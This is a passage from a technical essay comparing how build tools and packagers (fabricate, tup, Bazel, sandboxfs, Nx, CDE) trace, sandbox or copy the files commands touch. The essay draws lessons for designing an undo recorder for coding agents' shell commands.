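The shell opens `settings.ini` for writing, so fabricate records it as an output. A user who then runs `autoclean` to remove the new line loses the whole file. This happens even if the command also read the file, as most editing commands do, because `.deps` has one entry per file name for each command, and the output entry replaces the input entry.

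One of fabricate's own tests has to work around this. It runs `mv originalfile testfile`, and its cleaning step calls `autoclean`, which is meant to delete `testfile`. The test then creates a new `originalfile` with `touch`. This works because the original file was empty, but `touch` would not restore the contents of a non-empty file.

Directories are safer than files because `autoclean` removes them last, with a call that fails if a directory isn't empty. It makes no similar check before deleting a file, and doesn't even compare the file's current MD5 sum with the recorded one, which would show whether a user had edited it since.

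### The cost of tracing, and other ptrace tools

Waf's author timed a C++ project that took 56 seconds to build without tracing and 88 seconds under strace, or 57% longer. Extracting the dependencies from the logs added only three more seconds, so nearly all the extra time came from running the commands under strace. These figures come from a single project in 2015, and newer versions of strace can have the kernel skip the stops for calls that the user doesn't want to log. tup's early preloaded library added less overhead in Shal's tests, though on a different build.

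An agent's user might accept a slowdown of this size, since the agent also spends time waiting for the language model. But some commands behave differently under strace. Unless an administrator starts strace with a special option, programs such as `sudo` run without their extra privileges, so a command like `sudo apt install` would fail. A process can also have only one tracer at a time, so an agent couldn't use the debugger gdb, which also relies on ptrace.

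Users can still run fabricate in the style of its predecessor, memoize, by typing `fabricate.py` before a command. Fac, the build tool that can learn dependencies from failed runs, also uses ptrace, as do the packagers CDE and ReproZip. According to its documentation, Fac runs only on Linux and checks that the source files a build needs are in the project's Git repository. That check would help with undo. But Fac's developers face the same upkeep as fabricate's, and its repository last changed in February 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

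A recorder for undo could use ptrace directly and act at the first stop, before the kernel carries out the call. If the call would open a file for writing, shorten it, delete it or rename another file over it, the recorder would copy the file and then let the process continue. It would need only one copy of each file per command, since later changes don't affect what the file held at the start. It would read paths from the process's memory, so quotation marks and accented letters in them wouldn't cause problems.

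Such a recorder would still need a list of calls, but it wouldn't have to ignore unlisted calls silently. The kernel can stop the process at every system call, including calls newer than the recorder. strace prints a call it doesn't recognise as a bare number. A recorder could respond to such a call by marking the change record as possibly incomplete, or by pausing the command and asking the user before continuing.

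## Passing file operations through a file system: tup

A recorder that uses ptrace has to interpret many system calls, including several that do the same job. For example, a program can create a file with `open`, `openat`, `openat2` or `creat`. Before these calls reach the file system, the kernel turns them into a smaller set of operations, such as looking up a name, creating a file or renaming one. A tool can record those operations by serving the file system itself. Tup has done this on Linux since Shal replaced its preloaded library.

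### How FUSE works

When a program such as `cat` opens a file, a layer of the kernel called the Virtual File System works out which file system holds the path and passes the request on, as shayon.dev's *Building a Tiny Filesystem with FUSE* explains. For a typical Linux disk this is ext4, whose code is part of the kernel. FUSE, short for Filesystem in Userspace, lets an ordinary program do the work instead. Suppose a program serves a file system at `/view`, and a command opens `/view/page.h`:

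1. The kernel finds that `/view` is a FUSE file system and makes the command wait.
2. It sends the program a request through the device file `/dev/fuse`.
3. The program carries out the request in whatever way its author chose, and replies.
4. The kernel returns the reply to the command as the result of its system call, and the command carries on.

In a pass-through file system, the program needs no storage of its own because it performs each operation on the real files in another directory. A command therefore finds the same files at `/view` as in that directory. tup's file system mostly works this way, but it also records each access and controls where new files go.

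An undo tool could use step 3 as it would use ptrace's first stop, because the program could copy `notes.txt` before overwriting or deleting it.

### One command through tup

tup needs a rule for each command, in a file called `Tupfile`. For the C program that takes its page width from a header, the rule could be:

```
: report.c |> cc -o report report.c |> report
```

The inputs are on the left and the *declared outputs* on the right. Declared outputs are the files the developer says in advance the command will write. The header `page.h` isn't in the rule, because tup finds ordinary headers by itself.

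When a developer runs `tup`, tup mounts its file system on `.tup/mnt` inside the project and starts the compiler in a directory below that point. The compiler may then use paths that differ from the real ones. In the 2019 mailing-list thread *Debugging a program built with tup*, a developer's debugger could not match source paths to the real files because the paths began with a FUSE prefix containing `@tupjob-` and a number. The number presumably identifies the job, so that tup can distinguish commands that run at the same time.

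The compiler's child processes inherit its working directory, so their relative paths also go through the mount, regardless of their environment variables. An absolute path such as `/home/ana/project/page.h` would normally bypass the mount. To prevent this, tup can run the command in a chroot, which makes a process treat a chosen directory as the top of the file system.

In simplified form, tup then receives these operations:

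```
open     /home/ana/project/report.c    for reading
open     /home/ana/project/page.h      for reading
create   /home/ana/project/report      for writing
```

It performs each one and adds it to the list for that command.

tup doesn't have to interpret these paths any further, which was one of Shal's main arguments for the method in 2014. Shal's example is a program that calls `open("foo/../bar/baz.txt")`, where `baz.txt` is a symbolic link to `real.txt`. A preloaded library or a ptrace-based tool receives that string as it stands. It has to combine the string with the process's working directory, check whether `foo`, `bar` or `baz.txt` is a symbolic link, and follow any link it finds. It can't simply cancel out `foo/..` either. If `foo` is a link to a directory somewhere else, `..` leads to the parent of that other directory.

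The kernel does this work anyway to find the file, so tup receives two requests with complete paths, one to read the link `/home/marf/myproject/bar/baz.txt` and one to open `real.txt` in the same directory. It can record both as dependencies, since a change to either could change the result.

Passing operations through a file system avoids several faults of the other tracers. If `latest.txt` is a symbolic link and a command runs `rm latest.txt`, the file system receives a request to delete `latest.txt`, whereas fsatrace logs the link's target. When a program passes `openat` a directory descriptor, the kernel works out the path, which fabricate gets wrong. The file system also receives requests from Go programs such as `gofmt`, which can bypass the C library. A rename request includes both names, and a tool can check whether the new name is already in use before carrying out the request.

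Because tup serves the file system, it can also change which files a command finds. Some Tupfiles run a script that generates further rules. If the script lists a directory, tup leaves out generated files until it has read a rule that declares them, presumably so that the script produces the same rules whether or not the developer has already built the project. Roundy (2014), in *would ptrace work?*, suggested ptrace to tup's users as a simpler and more robust method, but noted that tup might then be unable to hide generated files from directory listings. Roundy later wrote Fac, which uses ptrace.

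### What tup does with the record

Tup treats every file that a command reads as a dependency and reruns the command when one of those files changes. The inputs listed in a rule only determine the order in which commands run. According to tup's July 2026 manual, changing a listed input doesn't cause a rerun if the command didn't read that file the last time it ran.

For generated files, tup is stricter. Suppose another command writes `page.h`:

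```
: |> echo "#define WIDTH 100" > %o |> page.h
: report.c | page.h |> cc -o report report.c |> report
```

Here `%o` stands for the name of the output. The second rule now has to list `page.h`, because otherwise the compiler might run too early and read an old `page.h` or find none. If the developer leaves it out, tup reports an error when it runs the compiler.

A command must write exactly the files its rule declares. In tup's test *t4192-quiet3.sh*, a rule declares `foo.o` but runs `touch bad.o`, and the test passes only if tup reports the write to `bad.o` as an error. An example in tup's *Explicit Variants* shows two messages for such a mistake, one about the undeclared file and one about the declared file that the command never wrote. Two commands also can't write the same file.

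An agent could not do its ordinary work under these rules. When it runs a formatter or installs a package, nobody has listed the files that the command will write, so tup would report errors even if the command did what the user wanted. But tup detects undeclared writes by monitoring all writes to the files it tracks. A recorder for undo could keep that monitoring and add the file to a change record instead of reporting an error.

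### Where new files go

To support undo, the recorder also has to save a file's prior contents. tup comes close to this because it doesn't put a command's new files in their final place immediately. According to a comment by Shal (2012) in *t4079-exit-failure2.sh*, another of tup's tests, if a command fails, tup should still move over the files that the command successfully created, but not those that aren't outputs.

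tup therefore keeps new files elsewhere until the command ends. Suppose the compiler creates `report` and an undeclared file `report.log`, then exits with an error. tup moves only `report` into place. The project directory never contains `report.log`, so the result for that file is the same as if its creation had been undone.

tup doesn't protect the declared output in this way, and moves the new `report` into place even though the command failed. With the `^o` flag, tup compares a command's new outputs with those from the previous run, so that it can skip later commands if nothing has changed. It must therefore keep the old version, or at least enough data about it, until it has made the comparison, but the manual doesn't describe any way to get the old version back.

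tup also deletes files on its own initiative. If a developer removes a rule, tup deletes the files that the rule used to generate, which is why it has no separate cleaning command. This is safer than fabricate's `autoclean`, because somebody declared each of those files as generated.

An undo tool could send every write to temporary storage and leave the project unchanged until the command ended. It would then save the old version of each file before replacing it, or discard the new versions if the user rejected them. Until then, even `sort names.txt > names.txt` would leave the original file intact, because the shell would have emptied only a temporary version.

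Editing an existing file this way takes more work than creating a new one. The command `echo "width = 100" >> settings.ini` adds a line to the end of the file, so the temporary version has to start as a copy of the original. If the command then reads `settings.ini`, the tool has to supply the temporary version, or the command will get the file without the new line. For `rm notes.txt`, the tool has to hide the file from the command while keeping it on the disk. tup's manual has rules for reading and writing but none for deleting a hand-written file, which a build command should rarely do.

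FUSE can also make a deletion harder to recognise. On Unix systems, a program can delete a file that it still has open and go on writing to it. In that case FUSE renames the file to something like `.fuse_hidden0000022500000001`, and sends the delete request to the program serving the file system only when the other program closes the file. *fuse_hidden files* demonstrates this with a few lines of code that delete `output.txt`. A recorder that logged the requests as they arrived would list a rename, followed by the deletion of a file with a meaningless name. To restore `output.txt`, it would have to connect the two.

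Redirecting a command's output files can cause problems for other programs, as tup's developers found. Developers often build several variants of a project, such as one for testing and one for release. In version 0.7, tup's file system redirected each variant's outputs to a separate directory, but the compiler was still given the original path. When `gcc -c foo.c -o foo.o` ran in the directory `sub`, `foo.o` appeared in `build/sub`. Debuggers then looked for source and object files in the wrong place. Version 0.8, which Shal announced in March 2024 on the project's Google Groups mailing list, *tup-users*, passes the real output path to the compiler. An undo tool could avoid the problem by moving each file back to the path that the command used.

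Build tools audited file access through a file system long before tup, and two of them also kept old versions of source files. ClearCase, a commercial version control system from the early 1990s, presented a project through its own file system. Its build program, clearmake, recorded which version of each file a build step read, and could reuse another developer's output if the records matched. Vesta, a research system from Digital Equipment Corporation, ran each tool in its own file system and stored every source file as an immutable version. Version control in both systems let developers return to a version they had checked in, but it would not have helped with a file that a command overwrote before anyone checked it in.

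### Files that a command looked for and did not find

tup keeps a record of failed searches too. Its manual uses the term *ghost nodes* for files that a command tried to access but that don't exist. One example is `local/page.h`, which gcc leaves out of its own list of headers because the search for it fails. Shal shows that gcc's developers could fix this by moving a single line of code, so that the compiler saves each path before it tries to open the file, but that would fix only gcc.

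A search for a header goes through tup's file system no matter which program makes it, so tup can record a missing path as a ghost. If someone later creates a file at that path, tup reruns the compiler instead of leaving the old header in use.

Failed searches are common. A compiler may try several directories for each header, and a shell tries the directories in `PATH` one by one to find a program. Because of this, tup omits ghosts when drawing its dependency graph unless the user asks for them.

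Ghosts could help with undo only when a command looks for a file such as `summary.txt`, doesn't find it and then creates it. The failed lookup shows that undo should delete the file, but a recorder can establish this more directly by checking whether the file exists when it receives the request to create it.

### What tup leaves out

By default, tup tracks only files inside the project, so it wouldn't record an agent's change to `.bashrc` in the home directory. The `updater.full_deps` setting extends tracking to the rest of the system, so that tup recompiles everything after a compiler update, for example. On Linux, the setting requires either root privileges or a kernel that supports user namespaces, which let an ordinary user set up a chroot. On macOS, it requires root privileges. According to the tup manual, the setting doesn't currently work with programs that may write to files outside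 the project, such as ccache, which stores compiler results for reuse.

Users' reports suggest that the boundary is less clear in practice. *Debugging a program built with tup* describes a build that tup stopped because a program had written an undeclared cache file to a temporary directory outside the project. But a participant in a 2024 Google Groups discussion remembered that tup lets commands do anything in temporary directories.

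Without user namespaces or root privileges, tup still runs, but commands can see the artificial working directories. Tup may also miss some dependencies, probably because absolute paths no longer go through the mount. A developer can add the `^c` flag to a rule to make its command fail in this situation. Failing would be a sensible default for an undo recorder, because a user who trusts an incomplete record could permanently lose a file.

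Inside the project, tup ignores its own `.tup` directory and anything named `.git`, `.hg`, `.bzr` or `.svn`, where version control systems keep their data. Unlike fabricate, it tracks other directories whose names begin with a dot, such as `.github`. But agents often use Git, and some Git commands change only files under `.git`. If an agent runs `git branch -D draft`, which deletes the branch `draft` even if it hasn't been merged, tup won't record the change. By default, though, tup warns the user when a command writes to one of these places.

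Developers can add their own exceptions. If a compiler writes a file called `license_file.txt` as a side effect, the developer can put `^license_file.txt` among the outputs, and tup will ignore that file. The text after the `^` is a regular expression, a pattern that can match many names, and tup ignores reads and writes of any file it matches. The manual urges extreme caution, because a careless pattern can easily stop tup from updating a file when it should.

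Some commands may not run under tup. In a 2023 Google Groups thread, a user asked about the error message "hard links are not supported". Some package managers install files by creating hard links, so an undo tool for agents would have to handle them. The tool would also miss changes made by processes that were already running outside the mount. For example, if an agent asks a database server to delete a table, the server changes its files directly, and the tool receives no request to record.

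### The cost of serving every read and write

The file system made tup slower, and in 2014 Shal described the effect as frustrating at times. Most of the delay came from reading and writing file contents. A build tool needs only the request to open a file, but each later read and write also went through tup, making the kernel switch to tup and back. If a request carries 128 KB, reading a 64 MB library takes 512 of these round trips. Shal and others had tried without success to get a change into Linux that would let reads and writes skip the program serving the file system.

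Linux 6.9, released in 2024, added such a feature, called FUSE passthrough. The program still receives the request to open a file, but it can refer the kernel to a real file that it has opened itself. The kernel then reads and writes that file directly. Requests to rename or delete files still go to the program.

Passthrough would suit an undo recorder well. The recorder could copy a file's old contents when a command opened it for writing, and it would not have to handle the writes that followed.

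tup itself may not use the feature yet. It could do so only through a recent version of the FUSE library. Debian's *Source Package* lists version 3 of the library among the software needed to build tup 0.8, and support for passthrough came in that series. However, tup's July 2026 manual doesn't mention passthrough or include a setting for it. Linux also restricted the feature to privileged programs when it was new, and many developers run tup as ordinary users.

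On macOS, tup still relies on FUSE, although Shal had considered returning to preloading there. macOS doesn't include FUSE, so developers have to install it. tup's home page recommends FUSE-T, which needs no kernel extension, and a patched library that fixes a problem with unmounting. The older macFUSE also works if the user allows its kernel extension in the system's security settings.

Mounting a file system for every build can cause trouble on Linux too. When Roundy tried tup on a work computer in 2014, it stopped with a permission error and left its file system mounted. The home directory was on a network server where the administrator's account, root, lacked its usual privileges, so even root could not unmount tup's file system. Roundy eventually suspected the file-synchronisation program Syncthing, perhaps in combination with the network drive. The NixOS Wiki also describes tup failing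 to unmount its file system when the helper program `fusermount` is missing or lacks the necessary privileges.

Containers, which developers often use to confine agents, add a further obstacle. To run in a Docker container, the example on shayon.dev needs access to `/dev/fuse` and a capability called `SYS_ADMIN`, which includes many of an administrator's powers. Giving an agent's container the same powers would weaken its protection. For build servers without FUSE, tup can generate a shell script that runs all the commands without tracking them, but undo needs the tracking. A recorder could instead serve the file system from outside the container and share only the mounted directory with the agent. If the agent runs under a different user account, this may require the FUSE setting `user_allow_other`, which Roundy was reluctant to enable on a machine with several users.

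## Confining a command to declared files: Bazel

Bazel requires the developer to declare the inputs and outputs of every build step in advance. Its sandbox does not discover which files a command uses. Bazel runs the command in a directory that holds the declared inputs and then keeps only the declared outputs, so it doesn't need to watch the command's writes. tup also holds a command to its declared outputs, but it does so by watching the writes and reporting an error if they don't match the declaration.

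The strictness protects Bazel's cache. Bazel stores the results of each step, often for a whole team, and uses the declared inputs to decide whether a stored result is still valid. An undeclared input can leave a result stale, as it did with make, but here everyone who shares the cache can get it. According to Bazel's documentation, wiping the whole shared cache to remove one bad entry isn't feasible.

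### One action from start to finish

Bazel's term for a single build step, such as one run of the compiler, is an *action*. Suppose a project has a file of sales figures in the directory `stats`, and a developer wants a build step that counts its lines:

```
genrule(
    name = "summary",
    srcs = ["sales.csv"],
    outs = ["summary.txt"],
    cmd = "wc -l < $(location sales.csv) > $@; date > run.log",
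)
```

The declared inputs are in `srcs` and the declared outputs in `outs`. Before running the command, Bazel replaces `$(location sales.csv)` with the input's path and `$@` with the output's path. The command writes the count to the declared output, `summary.txt`, and the date to `run.log`, which isn't declared.

On Linux, Bazel then does the following:

1. It creates a *staging directory*, a separate directory in which the command will run and from which Bazel will later move the results to their real place. It puts a symbolic link to `sales.csv` there and creates a place for the output.
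2. It starts the command inside a set of Linux namespaces, which give a process its own view of parts of the system. In this view, the whole disk is read-only except for the staging directory.
3. The command runs. It reads `sales.csv` through the link and writes both of its files in the staging directory.
4. Bazel kills any process that the command left running in the background.
5. It moves `summary.txt` to the real output tree, which is separate from the source files.
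6. It deletes the staging directory and everything still in it.

Before step 5, the directory looks roughly like this:

```
stats/sales.csv -> (the real file)      link, deleted
bazel-out/.../stats/summary.txt         declared, moved out
run.log                                 undeclared, deleted
```

Bazel reports no error for `run.log`, since the action produced its declared output. The developer might not learn that the file existed until a later step fails to find it. The `--sandbox_debug` option keeps the staging directory for inspection, but Bazel's documentation recommends it only for debugging, because the old directories gradually fill the disk.

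Sandboxing makes undeclared inputs easier to notice. VirtusLab's *2.3.2 Sandboxing*, part of a guide to Bazel, has a rule that runs `cat config/input.txt` without declaring the file as an input. Under Bazel 9.0.0 the step failed with "No such file or directory", although the file was in the project, and the same rule worked without the sandbox. Likewise, if a developer forgot to declare `page.h`, the compiler would fail immediately in the sandbox, whereas make would give no warning.

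For this comparison, VirtusLab had to give the two runs different environment settings, because Bazel's cache doesn't distinguish a sandboxed run from an unsandboxed one. A developer who turns the sandbox on can therefore get a stored result from an earlier unsandboxed run, with no sign of the missing declaration.

### What still gets through

The `cat` command failed because it used a relative path, which starts from the staging directory. The absolute path `/home/ana/project/config/input.txt` would have worked. According to Bazel's documentation, sandboxed processes can read any file on the disk, and the sandbox doesn't hide the host environment. A program can also follow the link to `sales.csv` to its real location and find the neighbouring files there. A successful sandboxed build is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the declarations are complete.

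A missing file doesn't always cause a failure either. Many programs look for an optional settings file and use default values if they don't find one. In the sandbox, such a program would not see the project's undeclared settings file and would produce a different result without any error. tup would have recorded the failed search as a ghost, but Bazel's sandbox keeps no such record. vznjs, a small task runner, also hides undeclared files on Linux, and its *src/exec/sandbox-runtime.ts* describes this gap and a plan to close it with strace.

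For undo, stray writes matter more than stray reads, and here Bazel's versions differ a good deal:

| Version | Undeclared project file, by relative path | Same file, by absolute path | Write outside the staging directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux (`linux-sandbox`) | not found | readable | fails |
| Linux, hermetic (experimental) | not found | not found, unless the user adds its directory | fails |
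| macOS (`darwin-sandbox`) | not found | readable | fails, with some exceptions |
| Portable (`processwrapper-sandbox`) | not found | readable | succeeds |
| No sandbox (`local`) | readable | readable | succeeds |

The portable version creates the staging directory and moves the declared outputs, but it doesn't restrict the command in any other way. Suppose a command runs `echo "May,120" >> stats/sales.csv`. The staging directory contains only a link to that file, so the shell opens the real one. On Linux the write fails because the real file is on the read-only part of the disk. In the portable version the write succeeds, making an undeclared change to the developer's source file. `rm stats/sales.csv` would be harmless in both versions because it removes only the link.

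Bazel silently falls back to the portable version when its Linux sandbox isn't available. This normally happens inside a Docker container, because Docker's default security settings block the system calls that set up namespaces. Bazel's documentation gives an example of what the Linux sandbox prevents: a buggy test running `rm -rf` on the home directory. After the fallback, nothing in Bazel would prevent this. If developers request `linux-sandbox` by name, Bazel stops at the start of the build when it isn't available. An undo tool should also stop rather than silently fall back, especially since many people run agents in containers.

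On macOS, Bazel uses Apple's `sandbox-exec` program. According to VirtusLab's *5.8.3 macOS Sandboxing Challenges*, Bazel 9.0 generates a policy that denies writes except in the staging directory, temporary directories and some of the user's cache, log and developer directories. A command's changes in those places remain after the action ends. The macOS sandbox also lacks the separate process namespace that Bazel uses on Linux to find and kill background processes.

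The hermetic version on Linux addresses the problem with absolute paths by letting the command access only the directories that the user adds, not the whole disk. VirtusLab's *5.8.1 Symlink Forests* describes how Bazel stages the inputs here as hard links, or copies them if they are on another file system. The reason is presumably that symbolic links to files outside the accessible directories would be broken. But a hard link is a second name for the same file, so a command that wrote to such an input in place would change the original too, unless Bazel blocked or detected the write.

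Starting a Java compiler takes time, so instead of starting a new process for each action, Bazel can keep one compiler running as a *persistent worker* and send it one action after another. The compiler can then keep its own cache, which sandboxing effectively disables. Bazel normally sandboxes these workers only if the developer passes `--worker_sandboxing`, and its documentation warns that the guarantees are weaker. Like tup's file system, a sandbox for an agent would not cover work that a command passed to a process already running outside it.

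With the `local` setting there is no staging directory. The command runs in a directory that all unsandboxed actions share, and `run.log` stays there.

### sandboxfs

Setting up and removing a staging directory takes at least two system calls per link, one to create the link and one to delete it, plus more for the directories. Setup and cleanup time depends on the number of files rather than the number of build rules, so one action with a huge set of compiler files can take longer to prepare than many small ones. According to Bazel's documentation, the slowdown on Linux is rarely more than a few percent. Bazel 9.0 reduces it by reusing old staging directories, removing the entries that the next action doesn't need and keeping any links that are still correct.

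macOS was much worse. Google's developers had turned the sandbox off by default there, on the theory that symbolic links were too slow. Bazel's *Introducing sandboxfs* (2017) presented an alternative, a file system that replaced the links. Bazel sent it a list that paired each path in the sandbox with a real file, for example `stats/sales.csv` with `/home/ana/project/stats/sales.csv`. sandboxfs then served a directory in which those files appeared at once. They looked like ordinary files, so a program couldn't follow a link out of the sandbox to find their neighbours.

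sandboxfs used FUSE, so every read and write passed through it. The developers expected this to pay off because most actions don't spend most of their time on file access and don't open all of their declared inputs. Its author, writing in jmmv.dev's *whatever happened to sandboxfs* (2025), describes the setup as taking constant time. That is a little generous, since Bazel still had to go through all the inputs to make the list, as VirtusLab points out.

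Bazel's *Preliminary sandboxfs support and performance results* (2018) announced that sandboxfs support was ready for testing, and was aimed at users who had found sandboxing too slow to use. In promising early results, sandboxfs made one iOS app build 55% slower, compared with 270% for the link-based sandbox, but that was still too slow to turn the sandbox on for everyone.

The links may not have been the main problem. sandboxfs's author never showed in small benchmarks that macOS handled them much more slowly than Linux. However, the Objective-C and Swift compilers save data on disk to speed up their next run, and the sandbox kept that data from persisting between runs, which no faster way of preparing the directory could have fixed.

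The first version of sandboxfs, written in Go, was slow because of its FUSE library. A rewrite in Rust fixed that, but the format of the messages between Bazel and sandboxfs then became a bottleneck. Bugs and limits in OSXFUSE, the macOS version of FUSE at the time, ruled out an important optimisation. In 2019 OSXFUSE became closed source, and around the same time Apple deprecated the kernel extensions it depended on. Switching to a network file system protocol would have meant starting again, and the feature had limited benefit for teams that already ran their builds on remote machines. Bazel's documentation for version 6 still listed sandboxfs as an experimental option. Version 7 removed it, according to a 2024 note by a Gentoo Linux packager.

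The author still thinks Bazel needs something like sandboxfs. For recording changes, sandboxfs would have had much the same strengths as tup's file system. However, it redirected file operations to give commands the right inputs, and Bazel still relied on the developer's declarations.

### Nx reports violations instead

Nx is a build tool for repositories that contain many projects, mostly in JavaScript and TypeScript. Like Bazel, it relies on declared inputs and outputs for caching. In 2026, version 22.6 introduced task sandboxing, which compares those declarations with what each task reads and writes, and treats any undeclared read or write as a violation.

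Nx's *Task Sandboxing* gives the example of a build that writes to two directories, `dist` and `types`, but declares only `dist`. The first run leaves both in place, so everything works. Later, Nx finds the task in its cache and restores only `dist`, and projects that need the type declarations break. Bazel would have deleted `types` after the first run, so the developer would have discovered the mistake sooner. Nx leaves the files in place and reports the undeclared writes.

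An undeclared read can do more damage because it affects which result the cache returns. Hsu's *Can You Trust Your Build Cache?* describes a package whose build reads an undeclared, shared settings file outside the package. Someone with access to the cache could change that file to add malicious code and build the package first. Everyone else would then get the malicious version, because the cache can't tell the two builds apart. Nx found an accidental undeclared read in its own repository, where a link-checking task read 650 undeclared `index.html` files. Even after those pages changed, the task would still have passed based on old cached results.

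Nx's documentation clearly states that Nx observes tasks as they run, but is less clear about how. In March 2026, Nx described the feature as monitoring that did not block access to the rest of the file system. By June, the documentation used "confines" instead, though the behaviour it describes is still mostly observation. In Warning mode, a task with violations runs to the end, and in Strict mode it fails as soon as Nx detects a violation. In *Nx 22.7 Is Here*, Strumpflohner writes that Nx traces each task's real file operations.

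None of these pages mentions ptrace, FUSE or any other mechanism, but Nx's *Dedicated Compute Cluster* lists sandboxing among the features that need an isolated group of machines because they run with elevated capabilities. A preloaded library wouldn't need those capabilities, so Nx probably traces in the kernel or close to it. The documentation also doesn't specify whether Strict mode stops a forbidden write before it takes effect. This hardly matters for a cache, since the task fails either way, but a user who wants to recover an overwritten file would need to know.

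Strumpflohner argues that Nx offers the same guarantee as Bazel without rewriting a project's build rules, but this overstates what Warning mode does, since the unreliable result can still be used later. Nx may, however, catch a task that opens an undeclared project file by its absolute path, which Bazel's ordinary sandbox allows. The tracing runs only on Nx Agents, which are build machines in Nx's cloud rather than coding agents, so it can't record what a coding agent does on a laptop.

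Nx's reports are closer to a change record than anything Bazel's sandbox produces. They show every process that a task started and the files each one read and wrote. According to skills.sh's *Diagnose Sandbox Report*, a copy of instructions that Nx wrote for coding agents, the data also includes each process's parent and command. As with BuildXL's trace files, an undo tool could link each change to a command but would have to get each file's earlier contents elsewhere.

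### Staging an agent's commands

If an agent ran its commands in a staging directory, the tool could discard their changes by deleting the directory, without needing a log of what the commands did. Linux also enforces the limit on writes no matter how a program makes its system calls. A Go program such as `gofmt` can bypass a preloaded library, and fabricate's list can omit a new system call, but neither gap lets a program write to a read-only part of the disk.

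Bazel's rule is hard to apply to an agent because the agent would have to declare which files a command will change before running it. `gofmt -w .`, for example, rewrites whichever Go files aren't already formatted, and nobody has a list of them beforehand. Suppose the agent declared `main.go` and the command also reformatted nine other files. A tool that followed Bazel's rule would keep the new `main.go` and delete the new versions of the other nine, but the agent would go on working as if all ten had changed. Deleting undeclared files in a build exposes a mistake in the rules, but doing so after an agent's command destroys work that the user asked for.

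If the agent declared the entire project directory as its output, the tool would keep every change made there, including unwanted ones. For example, if a command emptied `notes.txt` by mistake, the tool would move the empty file into place with the other files.

The tool would also have to replace Bazel's links. Build steps mostly read existing files and create new ones, while agents mostly edit existing files, and an edit through a link to a read-only disk would fail. Each edit needs a writable copy of the original, as with temporary storage in a FUSE file system. The tool could copy the whole project first, or use a file system that copies a file only when a command first writes to it. It can't copy only the declared inputs, because a search or a test run may read any file in the project.

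Bazel's method of moving chosen files out of the staging directory does not carry over deletions. If an agent runs `rm notes.txt` in that directory, the original is still in the project, so `notes.txt` would reappear once the tool deleted the staging directory. To catch the deletion, the tool has to compare the staging directory with the original project and treat a missing file as a change.

An agent's tool therefore has to replace the declaration with a list made after the command has run, and let the user choose from it:

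1. The command runs in a private, writable version of the project.
2. The tool compares that version with the original and lists every file that the command created, altered, renamed or deleted.
3. The user chooses which changes to keep, or sets a policy in advance, such as accepting all edits to source files but asking about deletions.
4. The tool saves the prior contents of each file that it is about to replace or delete, and then applies the chosen changes.

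The saved contents in step 4 are necessary because the staging directory helps only until the user accepts the changes. If the user finds a mistake the next morning, the directory is gone and the project contains the new versions. The tool should also check that the user hasn't edited any of these files since the command started.

Nx already gives its users a similar choice. Nx's *Fix sandbox violations* has developers review each unexpected read or write. They declare the file if the task needs it, fix the task if the access is a bug, or exclude the path if the access is harmless. Excluding a path is a last resort because Nx then stops tracking it. An undo tool could also hide routine files such as logs from the list, but it should still save their prior contents, since a file that looks unimportant can turn out to matter.

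The list could be too long to review. Nx instructs coding agents not to open the raw reports because these can exceed 50,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Instead, a script reduces each report to a summary of 3 to 5 KB that groups the violations by directory and file type. An agent that installs a package can create thousands of files, and a user who has to approve them one at a time will soon approve everything. Grouping the files would let the user accept the package's directory as a whole and look more closely at a change to a hand-written file such as `settings.ini`.

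Choosing which changes to keep also becomes harder when commands depend on each other. Bazel prepares a separate set of inputs for each action and passes on only declared outputs, but an agent's second command often needs files the first one left behind. The staging directory would therefore have to last for several commands, perhaps for the whole task. That would also preserve the kind of compiler data whose loss slowed down iOS builds. But if the first command renames a function and the second updates its callers, keeping only the second set of changes would break the program. The tool could reduce this risk by recording which command made each change and running the project's tests on the user's selection before applying it.

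## Copying the files a command used: CDE and ReproZip

A reproducibility packager traces a command and copies the files that the command uses into a directory like Bazel's staging directory, without requiring a developer to declare them. These copies bring packagers closer than most build tools to supporting undo, but how much they would help depends on when the packager makes them.

### How CDE makes and runs a package

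CDE, short for code, data and environment, is a packager from Stanford University. Guo and Engler (2011), in *CDE*, use the example of Alice, a climate scientist whose weather simulation needs Python libraries that a colleague, Bob, doesn't have. Alice types `cde` in front of the usual command:

```
cde python weather_sim.py tokyo.dat
```

The simulation runs normally while CDE traces it with ptrace. When the script loads the library `/usr/lib/weather.so`, CDE copies the file to `cde-package/cde-root/usr/lib/weather.so`, so the package has the same directory structure as Alice's machine. Bob unpacks the package and runs the same command with `cde-exec` in front. He doesn't need to install anything or have administrator rights.

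CDE consists of strace and about 2,500 added lines of C. It intercepts 48 system calls, three times as many as fabricate:

| System calls, including variants | While making a package | While running a package |
|---|---|---|
| access by path: `open`, `creat`, `mknod`, `stat`, `access`, `readlink`, `truncate`, `chmod`, `chown`, `utime` | copies the file into the package | redirects the path into the package |
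| changes to names and directories: `link`, `symlink`, `rename`, `unlink`, `mkdir`, `rmdir` | repeats the change in the package | redirects the path |
| local sockets: `bind`, `connect` | nothing | redirects the path |
| asking for the working directory: `getcwd` | updates its record of the directory | removes the package's own location from the answer |
| changing the working directory: `chdir`, `fchdir` | updates its record | updates its record |
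| starting a process: `fork`, `vfork`, `clone` | traces the new process | traces the new process |
| running a program: `execve` | copies the program and the dynamic linker | may start the program through the packaged linker |

Unlike fabricate, CDE therefore detects when a command deletes a file, changes its permissions or truncates it by path. But its list of system calls dates from 2011 and, like fabricate's, is out of date. For example, it lacks `renameat2`, which `mv` now tries first.

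For the calls in the first row, CDE checks the result after the kernel has carried out the call. If the file exists, CDE copies it. If the path is a symbolic link, CDE copies both the link and its target. CDE also searches each program file for file names and copies the files they refer to, because many programs load libraries whose names are stored in the program. This can add files that the program didn't open during the run. CDE ignores about a dozen directories, files and environment variables that would make no sense on another machine, including `/dev` and `/proc`.

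On Bob's machine, `cde-exec` intercepts a system call before the kernel carries it out. It first makes the process attach a 16 KB block of memory shared with CDE. When the script tries to open `/usr/lib/weather.so`, CDE writes the path of the packaged copy into this block and changes the call's argument to point there, so the kernel opens the copy.

This kind of redirection could protect files from an agent. If a program running under `cde-exec` deletes `/home/ana/notes.txt`, the kernel receives a path inside the package, so it deletes the copy there and does not touch any real file at the original path. A tool could redirect an agent's commands this way on the user's own machine, creating a staging directory without FUSE or namespaces. It would need to copy each file into that directory before redirecting the first call that uses the file. Any call the tool did not redirect would still reach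 the real files.

### Why CDE's copies come too late for undo

When CDE makes a package, it copies a file only after the call that opened it. With the mistaken command `sort names.txt > names.txt`, the result is as follows:

1. The shell asks the kernel to open `names.txt` for writing with the flag `O_TRUNC`.
2. The kernel stops the shell before carrying out the call. The names are still in the file, but CDE doesn't copy it yet.
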